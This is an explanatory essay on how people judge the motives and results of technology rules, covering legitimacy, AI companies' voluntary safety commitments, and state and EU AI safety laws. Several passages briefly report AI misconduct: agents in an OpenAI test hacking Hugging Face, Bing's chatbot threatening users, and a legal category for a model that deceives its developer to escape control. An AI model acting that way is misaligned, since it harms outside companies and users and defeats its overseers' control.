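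"Intention" also has a narrower meaning here than in Kling's hypothesis. It means the result the politician was trying to bring about, so a politician who chose the helpful policy only to keep his job would still count as well-intentioned. Voters who reward that choice are close to judging politicians by the foreseeable effects of their policies.

Voters' behavior in another experiment is harder to defend as good reasoning. Andrews and Bokemper divided people into competing groups and found that voters rewarded politicians from either group for good outcomes, but rewarded good intentions only in politicians from their own group. If voters were using intentions to predict what a politician would do next, they should have rewarded good intentions in the other group's politicians too, unless they doubted that those politicians would keep helping them.

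### Side effects that people call intentional

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Of those who read this story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he had helped the environment intentionally, though he was equally indifferent to it in both versions.

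People may judge laws the same way. If the sponsors of the scam-advertisement law knew that platforms would delete some honest advertisements, many people might say the sponsors harmed honest traders on purpose. Yet those people might give the sponsors no credit if advertisements for fake medicines disappeared too.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret Knobe's result. The philosopher Edouard Machery suggested that people see the harm as something the chairman chose to accept in exchange for what he wanted, whereas a benefit involves no such trade-off. Phelan and Sarkissian (2009), in *Is the ‘Trade-off Hypothesis’ Worth Trading For?*, presented evidence against this. *Unjustified side effects were strongly intended* (2017) found, in three experiments with 660 people, that harm seemed more intentional when the person had no good reason for causing it. That would make the judgement fairly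 sensible, since knowingly doing damage for little reason shows what a person is willing to do. But *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries* (2020) argues, from four experiments, that people take the question about helping more literally than the question about harming. If that is right, the gap between 82% and 23% partly reflects how people interpret the questions, and Knobe's result is weaker evidence about how they see motives.

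Politics adds a bias that differences in wording can't easily explain. *The partisan trade-off bias* (Goya-Tocchetto, Kay and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 1,236 people, covering taxes, environmental regulation, gun control and voting rights. If a party wants to close coal-fired power stations to reduce pollution, and miners will lose their jobs as a result, the party's opponents tend to think it wants the job losses, while its supporters see them as an unwanted side effect. Both Democrats and Republicans showed this bias, and it made people less willing to accept a deal with the other party.

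Distrust seems to be at least part of the cause, because the bias shrank when the researchers raised people's trust in the other party. Opponents could check their suspicion with Sargeant's test for double effect. They could offer an amendment to retrain the miners and see whether the sponsors welcome it.

### Profit and presumed harm

People are also suspicious of profitable companies. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) reports seven studies in which Americans tended to see profit as necessarily in conflict with the good of society. In an early version of the work, which Econlib described in 2010, people rated 40 large companies. The more profitable they thought a company was, the less value they thought it had for society, with a correlation of −0.62, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

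This correlation alone doesn't prove a bias against profit. A company can earn a lot because it makes an excellent product or because its customers have no alternative, and some lucrative industries, such as credit cards, may really do more harm than others.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues described invented organisations and changed only whether each was labelled for-profit or non-profit. One organisation in the early version collected donated blood plasma and sold it to hospitals. People expected the same activities to do more harm and less good when the label was for-profit. The label carries some information, because a company can pay its surplus to shareholders, while a non-profit has to keep the money for its mission. That may be a reason to value the non-profit more, but it is a poor reason to expect a company's plasma sales to do more harm.

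People also seem to believe that bad behaviour is profitable. *Why people distrust companies that make profit* (Rotterdam School of Management, 2018) reports that when participants were asked to imagine running a company, most thought worse practices would increase its profits. They became less suspicious when reminded that customers can choose between competing firms and tell each other about bad ones. Reminders of the opposite had no effect. *We have an ingrained anti-profit bias* (Jarrett, 2017) explains that people's ordinary judgements matched those they made when asked to assume that customers have few choices and know nothing about firms' reputations.

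People seem to picture every company as a monopoly that its customers can't see into. That picture fits a bakery poorly, but it better fits a social network that people can't leave without losing touch with their friends, or an AI company whose safety tests outsiders can't inspect. The suspicion that Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat as an error may therefore be more accurate for large technology firms than for most businesses. Jarrett replies that more profitable companies do better on measures such as environmental responsibility and philanthropy, but they can also afford to spend more on both.

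A replication database lists one attempt, from 2021, to repeat part of the research by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, and records the outcome as mixed. In nine experiments with 4,796 people, Freund, Flynn and O’Connor (*Big Is Bad*, 2024) found that distrust of profit-seeking is not universal and depends on an organisation's size. A startup may therefore meet less suspicion than Google would for endorsing the same rule.

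Suspicion of profit can cost charities money. Dan Pallotta's company organised fundraising walks for charities at a profit, which angered the public. A breast cancer charity dismissed the company and ran its own walks, and the charity's revenue fell by $60 million, according to Tuck School of Business' *Loving Capitalism, Hating Profit*. Other things may also have contributed to the fall.

People may even judge a company more harshly for doing good out of self-interest than for doing no good. *Tainted Altruism* (2014) found that when someone does good for selfish reasons, people compare him with a person who would have done it selflessly, and judge him less favourably. They don't spontaneously make that comparison when someone is merely selfish. An AI company that advertises its safety research might attract more criticism than a competitor that does none.

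### One rule or two

If people judge companies more harshly than governments for the same policy, they may be applying one rule to both but assuming different motives. For example, they might give any policy up to 5 points for its results and up to 2 for its motive. If they assume that a ministry means well and a company does not, a policy with perfect results would score 7 if it came from the ministry and 5 if it came from the company. Alternatively, they may be using two rules, such as forgiving a ministry's self-interest but not a company's. A study could test this by telling participants that both had the same motive. The gap should disappear if people are using one rule and persist if they are using two.

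The plasma experiment fits the idea of one rule, because changing the organisation's label changed what people expected it to do. But the experiment compared companies with non-profits, and voters may not view a government as they would a non-profit, because they know ministers want to win elections. The partisan studies suggest that people's assumptions about a government's motives depend on whether they support it, so at any time a large part of the public may assume its motives are bad.

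The climate experiment by Marie and colleagues did compare a minister with a chief executive and state their motives. Participants still judged the two differently, but they supported the minister's policies less, by about 0.35 standard deviations. Part of the gap may reflect whose money was at stake. An ineffective policy wasted €13 billion, which came from public funds if a minister adopted it and from the company if a chief executive did, and the gap was wider for ineffective policies. But the selfish minister's effective policy would have saved the state €13 billion, and it still scored 5.04 against the chief executive's 5.65. Perhaps French people expect more of public servants, as Marie and colleagues suggest about their earlier studies, which would mean that people apply a second, stricter rule to governments. Participants might also simply have disliked politicians.

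There is decent evidence that Americans presume worse motives in companies than in charities, but these experiments don't show that people judge companies more harshly than governments, or whether they should.

In *Intentions vs. consequences*, Kling advises paying less attention to motives. He cites César Hidalgo's finding that people judge machines more by consequences and humans more by intentions, and suggests that in a complex society we should often look at outcomes as if a disinterested machine had produced them. He believes social media has done harm that its builders did not intend. Like Friedman's advice, this is more useful for deciding whether to keep an old rule than for deciding whom to trust with the next one. Marie and colleagues accept that motives can be a reasonable guide to leaders who will make many more decisions, because a selfish leader may help the public only while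 it suits him.

None of these experiments tested a rule for technology firms. Most participants were French or American and answered questions online, and the French participants were told a policy's results as settled facts. In real disputes, people often disagree about the results, and someone who distrusts a law's sponsor may also doubt the figures that show it working. A better test would describe one age check for social media and vary whether a ministry or Meta introduced it, whether readers learn the motive, and how many children stopped using the platform. It would give some readers only a wide range for that number, since that is roughly what Australians know about their own law.

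## Should governments and companies be held to different standards?

The French participants who supported a minister's climate policies less than a chief executive's may have expected more of public servants. Whether they were right to do so depends partly on what entitles a minister or a chief executive to make decisions that affect other people.

### The right to decide

The usual word for this entitlement is *legitimacy*, which has a descriptive sense and a normative one. In the descriptive sense, a government is legitimate if people believe it has the right to rule. The sociologist Max Weber used the word this way, and thought the belief came from tradition, a leader's charisma or trust in legal rules. In the normative sense, a government is legitimate only if it really has that right. A dictator who controls the newspapers may persuade everyone that he has it when he doesn't.

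Normative legitimacy is also different from justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, in the philosopher John Rawls's view, legitimacy demands less than justice does, so a legitimate parliament can pass an unjust law. Philip Pettit, another philosopher, holds that a state might also impose a just social order illegitimately.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input legitimacy*, which comes from citizens having a say, mostly through elections, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from solving their problems. Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the idea of output legitimacy was used to answer critics of the European Union. Voters have only indirect control over much of what the EU does, but it has built a common market.

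Engel and his co-workers tested in a laboratory whether people want input into decisions for its own sake or for the sake of the output. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax, which went to an organisation from a list of ten. A random draw picked the organisation by default, but participants could pay for a say in the choice. The more influence this gave them, the more they would pay for it, and the more of their tax they paid. They seemed to value having a say for its own sake, but most of them also expected, correctly, that other people would choose organisations they found acceptable, so voting was a way to get a better result than the random draw. Engel concludes that people wanted input mainly for the sake of output.

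That is plausible for a choice between charities, because people can see at once whether they like the result, but it may not be true of laws. Economists still disagree about what effects the GDPR had in 2018, and citizens who can't tell whether a law worked may care more about whether they had a say in it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also based authority on what it does for people, but he was writing about legitimacy in the normative sense. On his view, an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a patient already has a reason to avoid dangerous medicines. Suppose she would judge 80 of 100 medicines correctly on her own, a drug agency would judge 95 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 23 medicines, and the agency will be right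 about 19 of those, so she would do worse if she overruled it whenever they disagreed. Raz therefore thought that a legitimate instruction should replace some of a person's own reasons rather than just be added to them.

A company could pass this test as easily as a government. If a platform recognises scams better than its users do, they have reason to follow its warnings. But being good at something doesn't by itself give anyone the right to control other people. A foreign economist who could write a better tax law than parliament has no right to tax anybody. Raz's partial answer was that on some matters, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

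The philosopher John Simmons argues that showing people are better off with a state than without one justifies having states, but doesn't show that a particular state may command a particular person. He thinks that requires the person's actual consent. Few people have ever consented to their government, so hardly any government could fully meet his standard. Still, his distinction is useful, since even an excellent dentist may not treat someone who has refused treatment.

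### The case for two standards

The usual argument for different standards has four premises:

1. Governments can force everyone in their territory to obey.
2. Voters can remove a government, and courts can stop it from breaking the law.
3. The public does not elect the people who run companies.
4. Customers who dislike a company can leave.

On this argument, a government has to get good results and show that it has the right to act, while a company only has to obey the law and keep its customers. People can protect themselves against either one by objecting or by leaving, which the economist Albert Hirschman called *voice* and *exit* in a 1970 book. Citizens mostly rely on voice because moving to another country is hard, while customers can rely on exit.

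The argument works well for a parliament and a bakery, but less well for a dominant platform. A shopkeeper who makes 80% of her sales through one platform is free to leave if it deletes her advertisements by mistake, but she would lose those sales, which is a bigger loss than most governments would impose as a fine. People can also be stuck on a social network that they all want to leave, because the first of 100 friends to move loses touch with the other 99.

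The platform can't put the shopkeeper in prison, and dominance doesn't always last, as MySpace's decline shows. But the fourth premise is weak here, so there is less reason to judge the platform only by whether it has kept its customers. Legislators could make leaving easier, for example by requiring networks to let their users exchange messages with users of other networks. Where that isn't practical, they could give users some of the protections that citizens have against officials, such as the right to hear the reasons for a decision and to appeal it.

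People who were never a company's customers can't protect themselves by leaving it. A job applicant in New York who is rejected by hiring software didn't choose the software, and a pedestrian hit by a driverless car may never have ridden in one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a case that involves both a company and a government, in which American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Defendants can't inspect the program because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to use it, but only with written warnings about its limits and not as the deciding factor in a sentence.

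People harmed by a product can often sue its maker. But they can't sue over harm they don't know about, and a company worth $1 billion that causes $10 billion of damage can pay for a tenth of it at most. People outside a company therefore need rules that apply before harm happens, and they have a better claim to a say in those rules than in the company's prices.

The second premise has problems too, because voters have only indirect control over most regulators. Engel explains that German constitutional law requires a chain of appointments in which voters elect parliament, parliament chooses the government, and public officials owe their posts to that government. Each link weakens voters' control. The EU's AI Act passed through an elected parliament, but much of what it requires in practice depends on technical standards written by bodies that voters don't choose. Some people have no vote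 at all, including the Australian children subject to the social media age limit.

Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI on six requirements. The US Food and Drug Administration, whose officials are unelected, got the top rating for accountability. It publishes its reasons, holds public meetings of outside advisers and can order recalls. The UK's AI Security Institute got the lowest rating for its power to correct or stop the systems it tests. A minister created it without legislation, and it can't force a company to show it a model or delay a release. The first premise therefore fails for the institute, which has less power than the companies it tests. These are one person's ratings, and Rost says other analysts could reasonably disagree with some of them.

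Elections evidently aren't the only way to make officials answerable. Political scientists use the term *throughput legitimacy* for the quality of the procedures an institution uses to make and apply its rules, and the FDA seems to have a good deal of it. The premises are better read as questions about any institution, public or private: how hard are its decisions to escape, and who can challenge them? A platform that millions of traders depend on may need to be more accountable than a small town's council.

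### The case for one standard

Even if governments and companies need different kinds of permission to act, people could still measure their results in the same way. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1969 that his colleagues often failed to do this. They compared a real market with an ideal, found that the market fell short, and concluded that the government should step in. He called this the *nirvana approach* and wanted economists to choose between "alternative real institutional arrangements" instead (reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2021).

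His main target was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that private companies would invest too little in invention, so the government or another body that didn't seek profit would have to pay for some of it. Demsetz replied that nobody could tell whether the government would do better by studying only the companies. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares this to a skating judge who watches the first skater and then gives the prize to the second without seeing her skate. (Demsetz admitted that Arrow did discuss some of the problems with government near the end of his paper.)

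Suppose a perfect rule would prevent $100 million of fraud a year, and platforms prevent $60 million without any rule. The platforms fall $40 million short of the perfect rule. But if a real rule, enforced by real officials, would raise the total only to $65 million and would cost $10 million to enforce, the public is better off without it.

Demsetz named three mistakes that the nirvana approach encourages. People assume that the alternative must be better because the present arrangement is bad, forget that the remedy has costs, or imagine that people will be better under it. Arrow had worried that investors avoid risk, and Demsetz pointed out that government employees avoid it too and that politicians are especially afraid of losing office.

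The opposite mistake is to compare a real government with an ideal market. New York enforced Local Law 144 badly, but that doesn't justify leaving hiring software to the market without evidence that employers would check their software for bias voluntarily. Similarly, Sacks prefers product liability to an approval process for AI, but the fair comparison is with liability as courts apply it, which can take years and may come too late.

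A chapter from the Fraser Institute, which favours free markets, comes close to this mistake itself. Arrow had complained that people couldn't buy certain contracts for sharing risk. The chapter calls their absence "a market success", on the grounds that markets weed out goods that cost more than they are worth. Demsetz's argument supports only the weaker claim that their absence doesn't prove the market has failed. Conversable Economist concludes more carefully that finding a market failure should only start a discussion of real institutions.

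The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan applied a similar rule to motives, notably in their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*. They argued that anyone comparing institutions should assume that people have the same motives in public and private life. One reason is that the same people work in both, and someone who leaves a platform's policy team for a ministry does not become less selfish by changing jobs. The other is caution, because a rule has to be safe even if the worst people who might use it do.

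For example, suppose officials can close websites without going to court. An honest official would use this power to save the public $10 million a year, while a corrupt one would do $200 million of damage by closing his critics' websites. If nine out of ten officials are honest, the power costs the public an average of $11 million a year (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11). Requiring a court order could be worthwhile even though most officials are honest.

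Brennan and Buchanan did not claim that everyone is always selfish. Assuming so can do harm, because safeguards slow down honest officials and may deter people who want to serve the public. Brennan and Buchanan's rule is more useful for designing safeguards than for predicting what a particular minister will do. It also helps correct the habit of presuming worse motives in companies than in charities.

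However, people with the same motives can have different rights. A judge and a victim's brother may both want a thief in prison because they are angry, but only the judge may send him there. Similarly, a minister and a platform's chief executive might both fight scams to advance their careers, but the minister can propose a law that binds every platform, while the chief executive can set rules only for her own. Brennan and Buchanan could accept this, because they thought a government's authority came from citizens' agreement to the rules it works under, not from its officials' better character. Their argument supports using one standard to predict behaviour and measure results, but it doesn't show that companies and governments have the same right to decide.

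### Companies that promise to serve the public

Some companies invite a stricter standard by claiming a public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both *public benefit corporations*, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside their shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, where both are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so the public can't sue even though the company is supposed to benefit them.

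Anthropic and OpenAI have both added further controls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). At Anthropic, a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company gains the power to choose a majority of the board over time. But the trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. The company proposed ending that control in December 2024 but dropped the idea five months later after outside pressure.

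Elon Musk's company xAI shows how easily a company can drop a public purpose. It became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and quietly gave up that status in May 2024. A year later, it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation.

People can fairly judge a company by the public purpose it claims. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so people can reasonably ask whether its products do. They wouldn't blame a bakery for failing to end hunger, because it doesn't claim that purpose. But OpenAI's mission doesn't give it authority over humanity, which hasn't agreed to the mission.

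Voluntary commitments are more specific than missions, so they are easier to check. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

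The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. Small differences mean little, since OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single question. Companies did worst at protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

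A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything, either. Every company got the point for reporting what its model can do, which companies have to tell customers anyway. Some of the scoring was also generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study therefore measures published evidence of compliance, which is an output. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done otherwise.

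The Brennan Center, a policy institute, found the same weakness in the AI Elections Accord, in which technology companies promised in 2024 to combat deceptive AI content in elections. The accord had no compulsory reporting, agreed measures or outside audit, so companies could gain goodwill by signing without showing what they had done.

Nobody seems to have repeated the White House scoring, but later audits cover similar promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing the most severe risks of their models. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such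 as aviation and nuclear power. The scores, which measure what the documents promise rather than what the companies did, ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised much more.

The Future of Life Institute also looked at conduct. In July 2026 it published grades for nine companies, based on 37 indicators and assigned by a panel of seven experts. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The two benefit corporations, Anthropic and OpenAI, came top. This is weak evidence that the legal form works, because Google DeepMind, part of an ordinary company, was close behind, and legal structure is itself one of the indicators. The institute also campaigns on AI, and two other indicators are whether a company answered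 its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

Its most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally since the Seoul signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own limits. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced some of its binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not promise to follow if other companies didn't.

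The companies have a serious defence in the prisoner's dilemma, since a pause by one of them alone might not have made anyone safer. But a promise to put safety first is most needed when companies are competing, and it protects nobody if it lapses then. Nobody outside the companies could block the changes either. Rost gives voluntary commitments the lowest rating for legitimacy and accountability, but acknowledges that the leading companies have done more for safety than any law required.

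California now gives some of these promises legal force. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This makes the promises more credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks already rely on phrases such as "may consider", which make a promise hard to break.

### Who may decide, and whether the decision worked

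Much of the dispute over standards comes from confusing whether a decision worked with who may make it. Judging whether a decision worked means examining its effects, and the method is the same for a ministry and a company. Who may make the decision depends on consent, law and whether the people affected can leave or object.

The answers call for different remedies. If parliament passes the scam-advertisement law and losses don't fall, it should amend the law, but the failure doesn't show that platforms should have made the rule instead. If a dominant platform bans all advertisements from small shops and fraud falls by 40%, the ban has worked against fraud. But the shopkeepers can still complain that a company they depended on shut them out without a hearing, and a further fall in fraud wouldn't resolve that complaint.

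Results have some bearing on who should decide next time. Voters have a reason to give an agency's powers to someone else if it fails for ten years, and legislators have a reason to let a company do some of the official testing if it has tested its models well. But legislators have to make that choice and be able to reverse it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's account of early 2026, Anthropic lost a contract because it refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic didn't need a public mandate to refuse, because a company may normally decline to sell something, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier. Whether the refusal prevented any harm depends on what any replacement supplier allowed.

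In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, within days of its release, citing national security. Anthropic couldn't avoid the order by finding another government, so the department needed legal authority for it. Whether the order was lawful depended on whether Congress had given the department that authority, not on whether the suspension made anyone safer. If Congress had not, a gain in safety would be a reason to change the law.

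## Judging AI rules before their effects are known

When the Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5, nobody could have measured whether the suspension made people safer. Officials who regulate a new technology often have to act on that little evidence, because if they wait for more, the technology may become too entrenched to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and people now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

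One of Collingridge's examples was the car. In the early 1900s a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. It could hardly have foreseen smog, or suburbs where people can't buy milk without driving. By the time those effects were obvious, millions of people had chosen their homes and jobs on the assumption that they would drive. He advised preferring technologies and policies that are easy to reverse, and looking hard for mistakes while they are still easy to undo.

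California's legislators have faced both halves of the dilemma, as they now have better evidence of AI's dangers than they had in 2024 but less control over who has the technology. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most capable AI models to assess whether those models could cause mass deaths, undergo yearly outside audits and keep a way to shut the models down. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight of the state's members of Congress had called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, now says his critics were wrong, but also that "the genie is out of the bottle" because anyone can download countless AI models.

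The attack doesn't prove the veto was a mistake. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, but he is defending his own bill, and nobody knows whether audits would have prevented the attack. A fair judgment of Newsom depends on how likely such an incident looked in 2024 and how much the bill could have been expected to help.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and 16 co-authors similarly argued that if legislators want "highly committal policy", they should have strong evidence of the risks it addresses. They asked for research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines. If a criminal can get from a model only what he could find in a library, restricting the model will do little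 good.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that legislators who demand too much evidence before acting may never get it, because companies decide what to disclose. When its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never publicly explained the cause. A clean record can also mislead people, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded. And industries have long used calls for more research to put off regulation, most famously over tobacco.

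Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, and *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that uncertainty can justify delaying a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, having outsiders assess risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

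A simple calculation illustrates the value of reporting rules. Suppose legislators see a 15% chance that a type of model is dangerous enough to restrict. Each year, failing to restrict dangerous models would cost the country $2 billion, while restricting models unnecessarily would cost $500 million. Waiting a year for better evidence has an expected cost of $300 million, compared with $425 million for restricting the models now, so legislators should wait. A reporting rule that costs $20 million and brings the evidence in six months would reduce the total expected cost of waiting to $170 million. If the chance of danger were 30%, legislators should restrict the models at once, and the reporting rule would help them find out sooner whether to lift the restriction.

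The harms of waiting and of acting fall on different people. If legislators wait and the danger is real, the victims may include many people who never used the model. Developers and their customers are worse off if legislators act and the danger isn't real. Developers therefore have a reason to ask for more evidence than the public would want. The calculation also depends on the evidence arriving. If only the companies can produce it and they prefer not to, legislators may know no more after a year than they did before.

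Bommasani and his critics agree on much of what governments should do. By July 2025, he and a larger group of co-authors had recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, track harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Casper and colleagues want most of the same things. Bommasani's group also suggested agreeing in advance which findings would trigger which responses, so that people who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how sure legislators should be before they restrict a model.

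Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 article didn't disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta. The authors should have disclosed them, but the ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, not to dismiss it. The critics' own argument is also weak where it calls the downside of making developers register their models "practically negligible" next to the large risks of AI. They should compare the downside with the amount of risk that registration would remove, which might also be small. New York City's bias audits, for example, are a process rule, and some of them produced evidence as worthless as scores from a random number generator.

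### Three laws with short records

California's SB 53 is largely a process rule. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices, and lets government bodies check that evidence. The law is based on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the work of a group of experts Newsom convened in 2024. The aims stated in its findings include keeping public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025).

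The law took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must publish a report on each frontier model before releasing it. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The visible outputs so far are mostly the companies' own documents. Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters that the office will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027, without identifying the models involved. In August 2026 the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

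The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of the reporting duty, and a state official told the same hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the incident may have met the condition about testing. It was harder to say without an investigation whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that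 officials need the report to find out whether the law required one.

A rule meant to warn officials of emerging risks therefore missed a prominent one. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. To know whether SB 53 is achieving its aim, an evaluator would need to know what officials have learned from mandatory reports that they would not have learned otherwise, and what they did about it.

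California has already begun to revise its approach. In September Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), and in November his administration published recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these recommendations, which are not yet law, the state would set baseline safety standards itself, require independent testing at every stage from training to release, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown.

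New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 it has no effects to judge. Governor Kathy Hochul has presented it as a way to protect the public by making the largest developers answer for their safety practices. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with extra duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

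So far the law has produced the offices that will run it. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the first appointment in September. Registration for developers opened on November 10, and *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later. But New York defines critical safety incidents exactly as California does, so its shorter reporting deadline won't help with an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Illinois uses the same definition, and *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares the three states' laws. New York also exempts the reports from its public records law, which may make companies more candid but will prevent outsiders from checking whether the reports did any good.

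The EU's AI Act has the broadest stated aims. It is meant to promote trustworthy AI, protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. These aims can conflict. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's outputs include a code of practice that most leading developers have signed, though Meta refused.

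The EU heard from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI says the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation of such incidents, so officials may have to rely on the company's account. Nobody has yet shown that the law has made any model safer. As with the GDPR, other countries make a poor control group because developers sell much the same models everywhere.

### Approval before harm, or liability after it

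The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and the proposals of 2026 differ in what officials or courts would judge and when. Congressman Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he wants a new institute to regulate reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results. The institute would judge how companies train a model before the model is finished. A licensing agency, which AI companies have asked for, would judge the finished model before its release. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force formed in October, wants developers to disclose incidents immediately, so officials would examine a model's behavior after something had gone wrong. In the September dispute over slowing AI down, David Sacks preferred to rely on product liability, under which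 courts mostly judge harm that has already occurred. The choice will probably fall to the next Congress. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that an industry coalition hopes for more attention to consumer protection when Democrats take the majority in January.

In September, Zephyr Teachout made the fullest recent case for liability in The Capitol Forum. She argues that it can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because investors won't finance a product that could bankrupt its maker. A company that wants to sell shares must disclose its major risks, and she expects investors to refuse to buy if one of those risks is that its product could destroy civilisation. Lawsuits also bring out information, as when people who sued drug companies forced them to reveal risks that regulators had missed. And any injured person or state attorney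 general can sue, so an industry can't escape the law by capturing one federal agency. Teachout would accept new safety laws on top of liability, but she objects to replacing existing law with a special regime for AI, because companies would find it easier to control.

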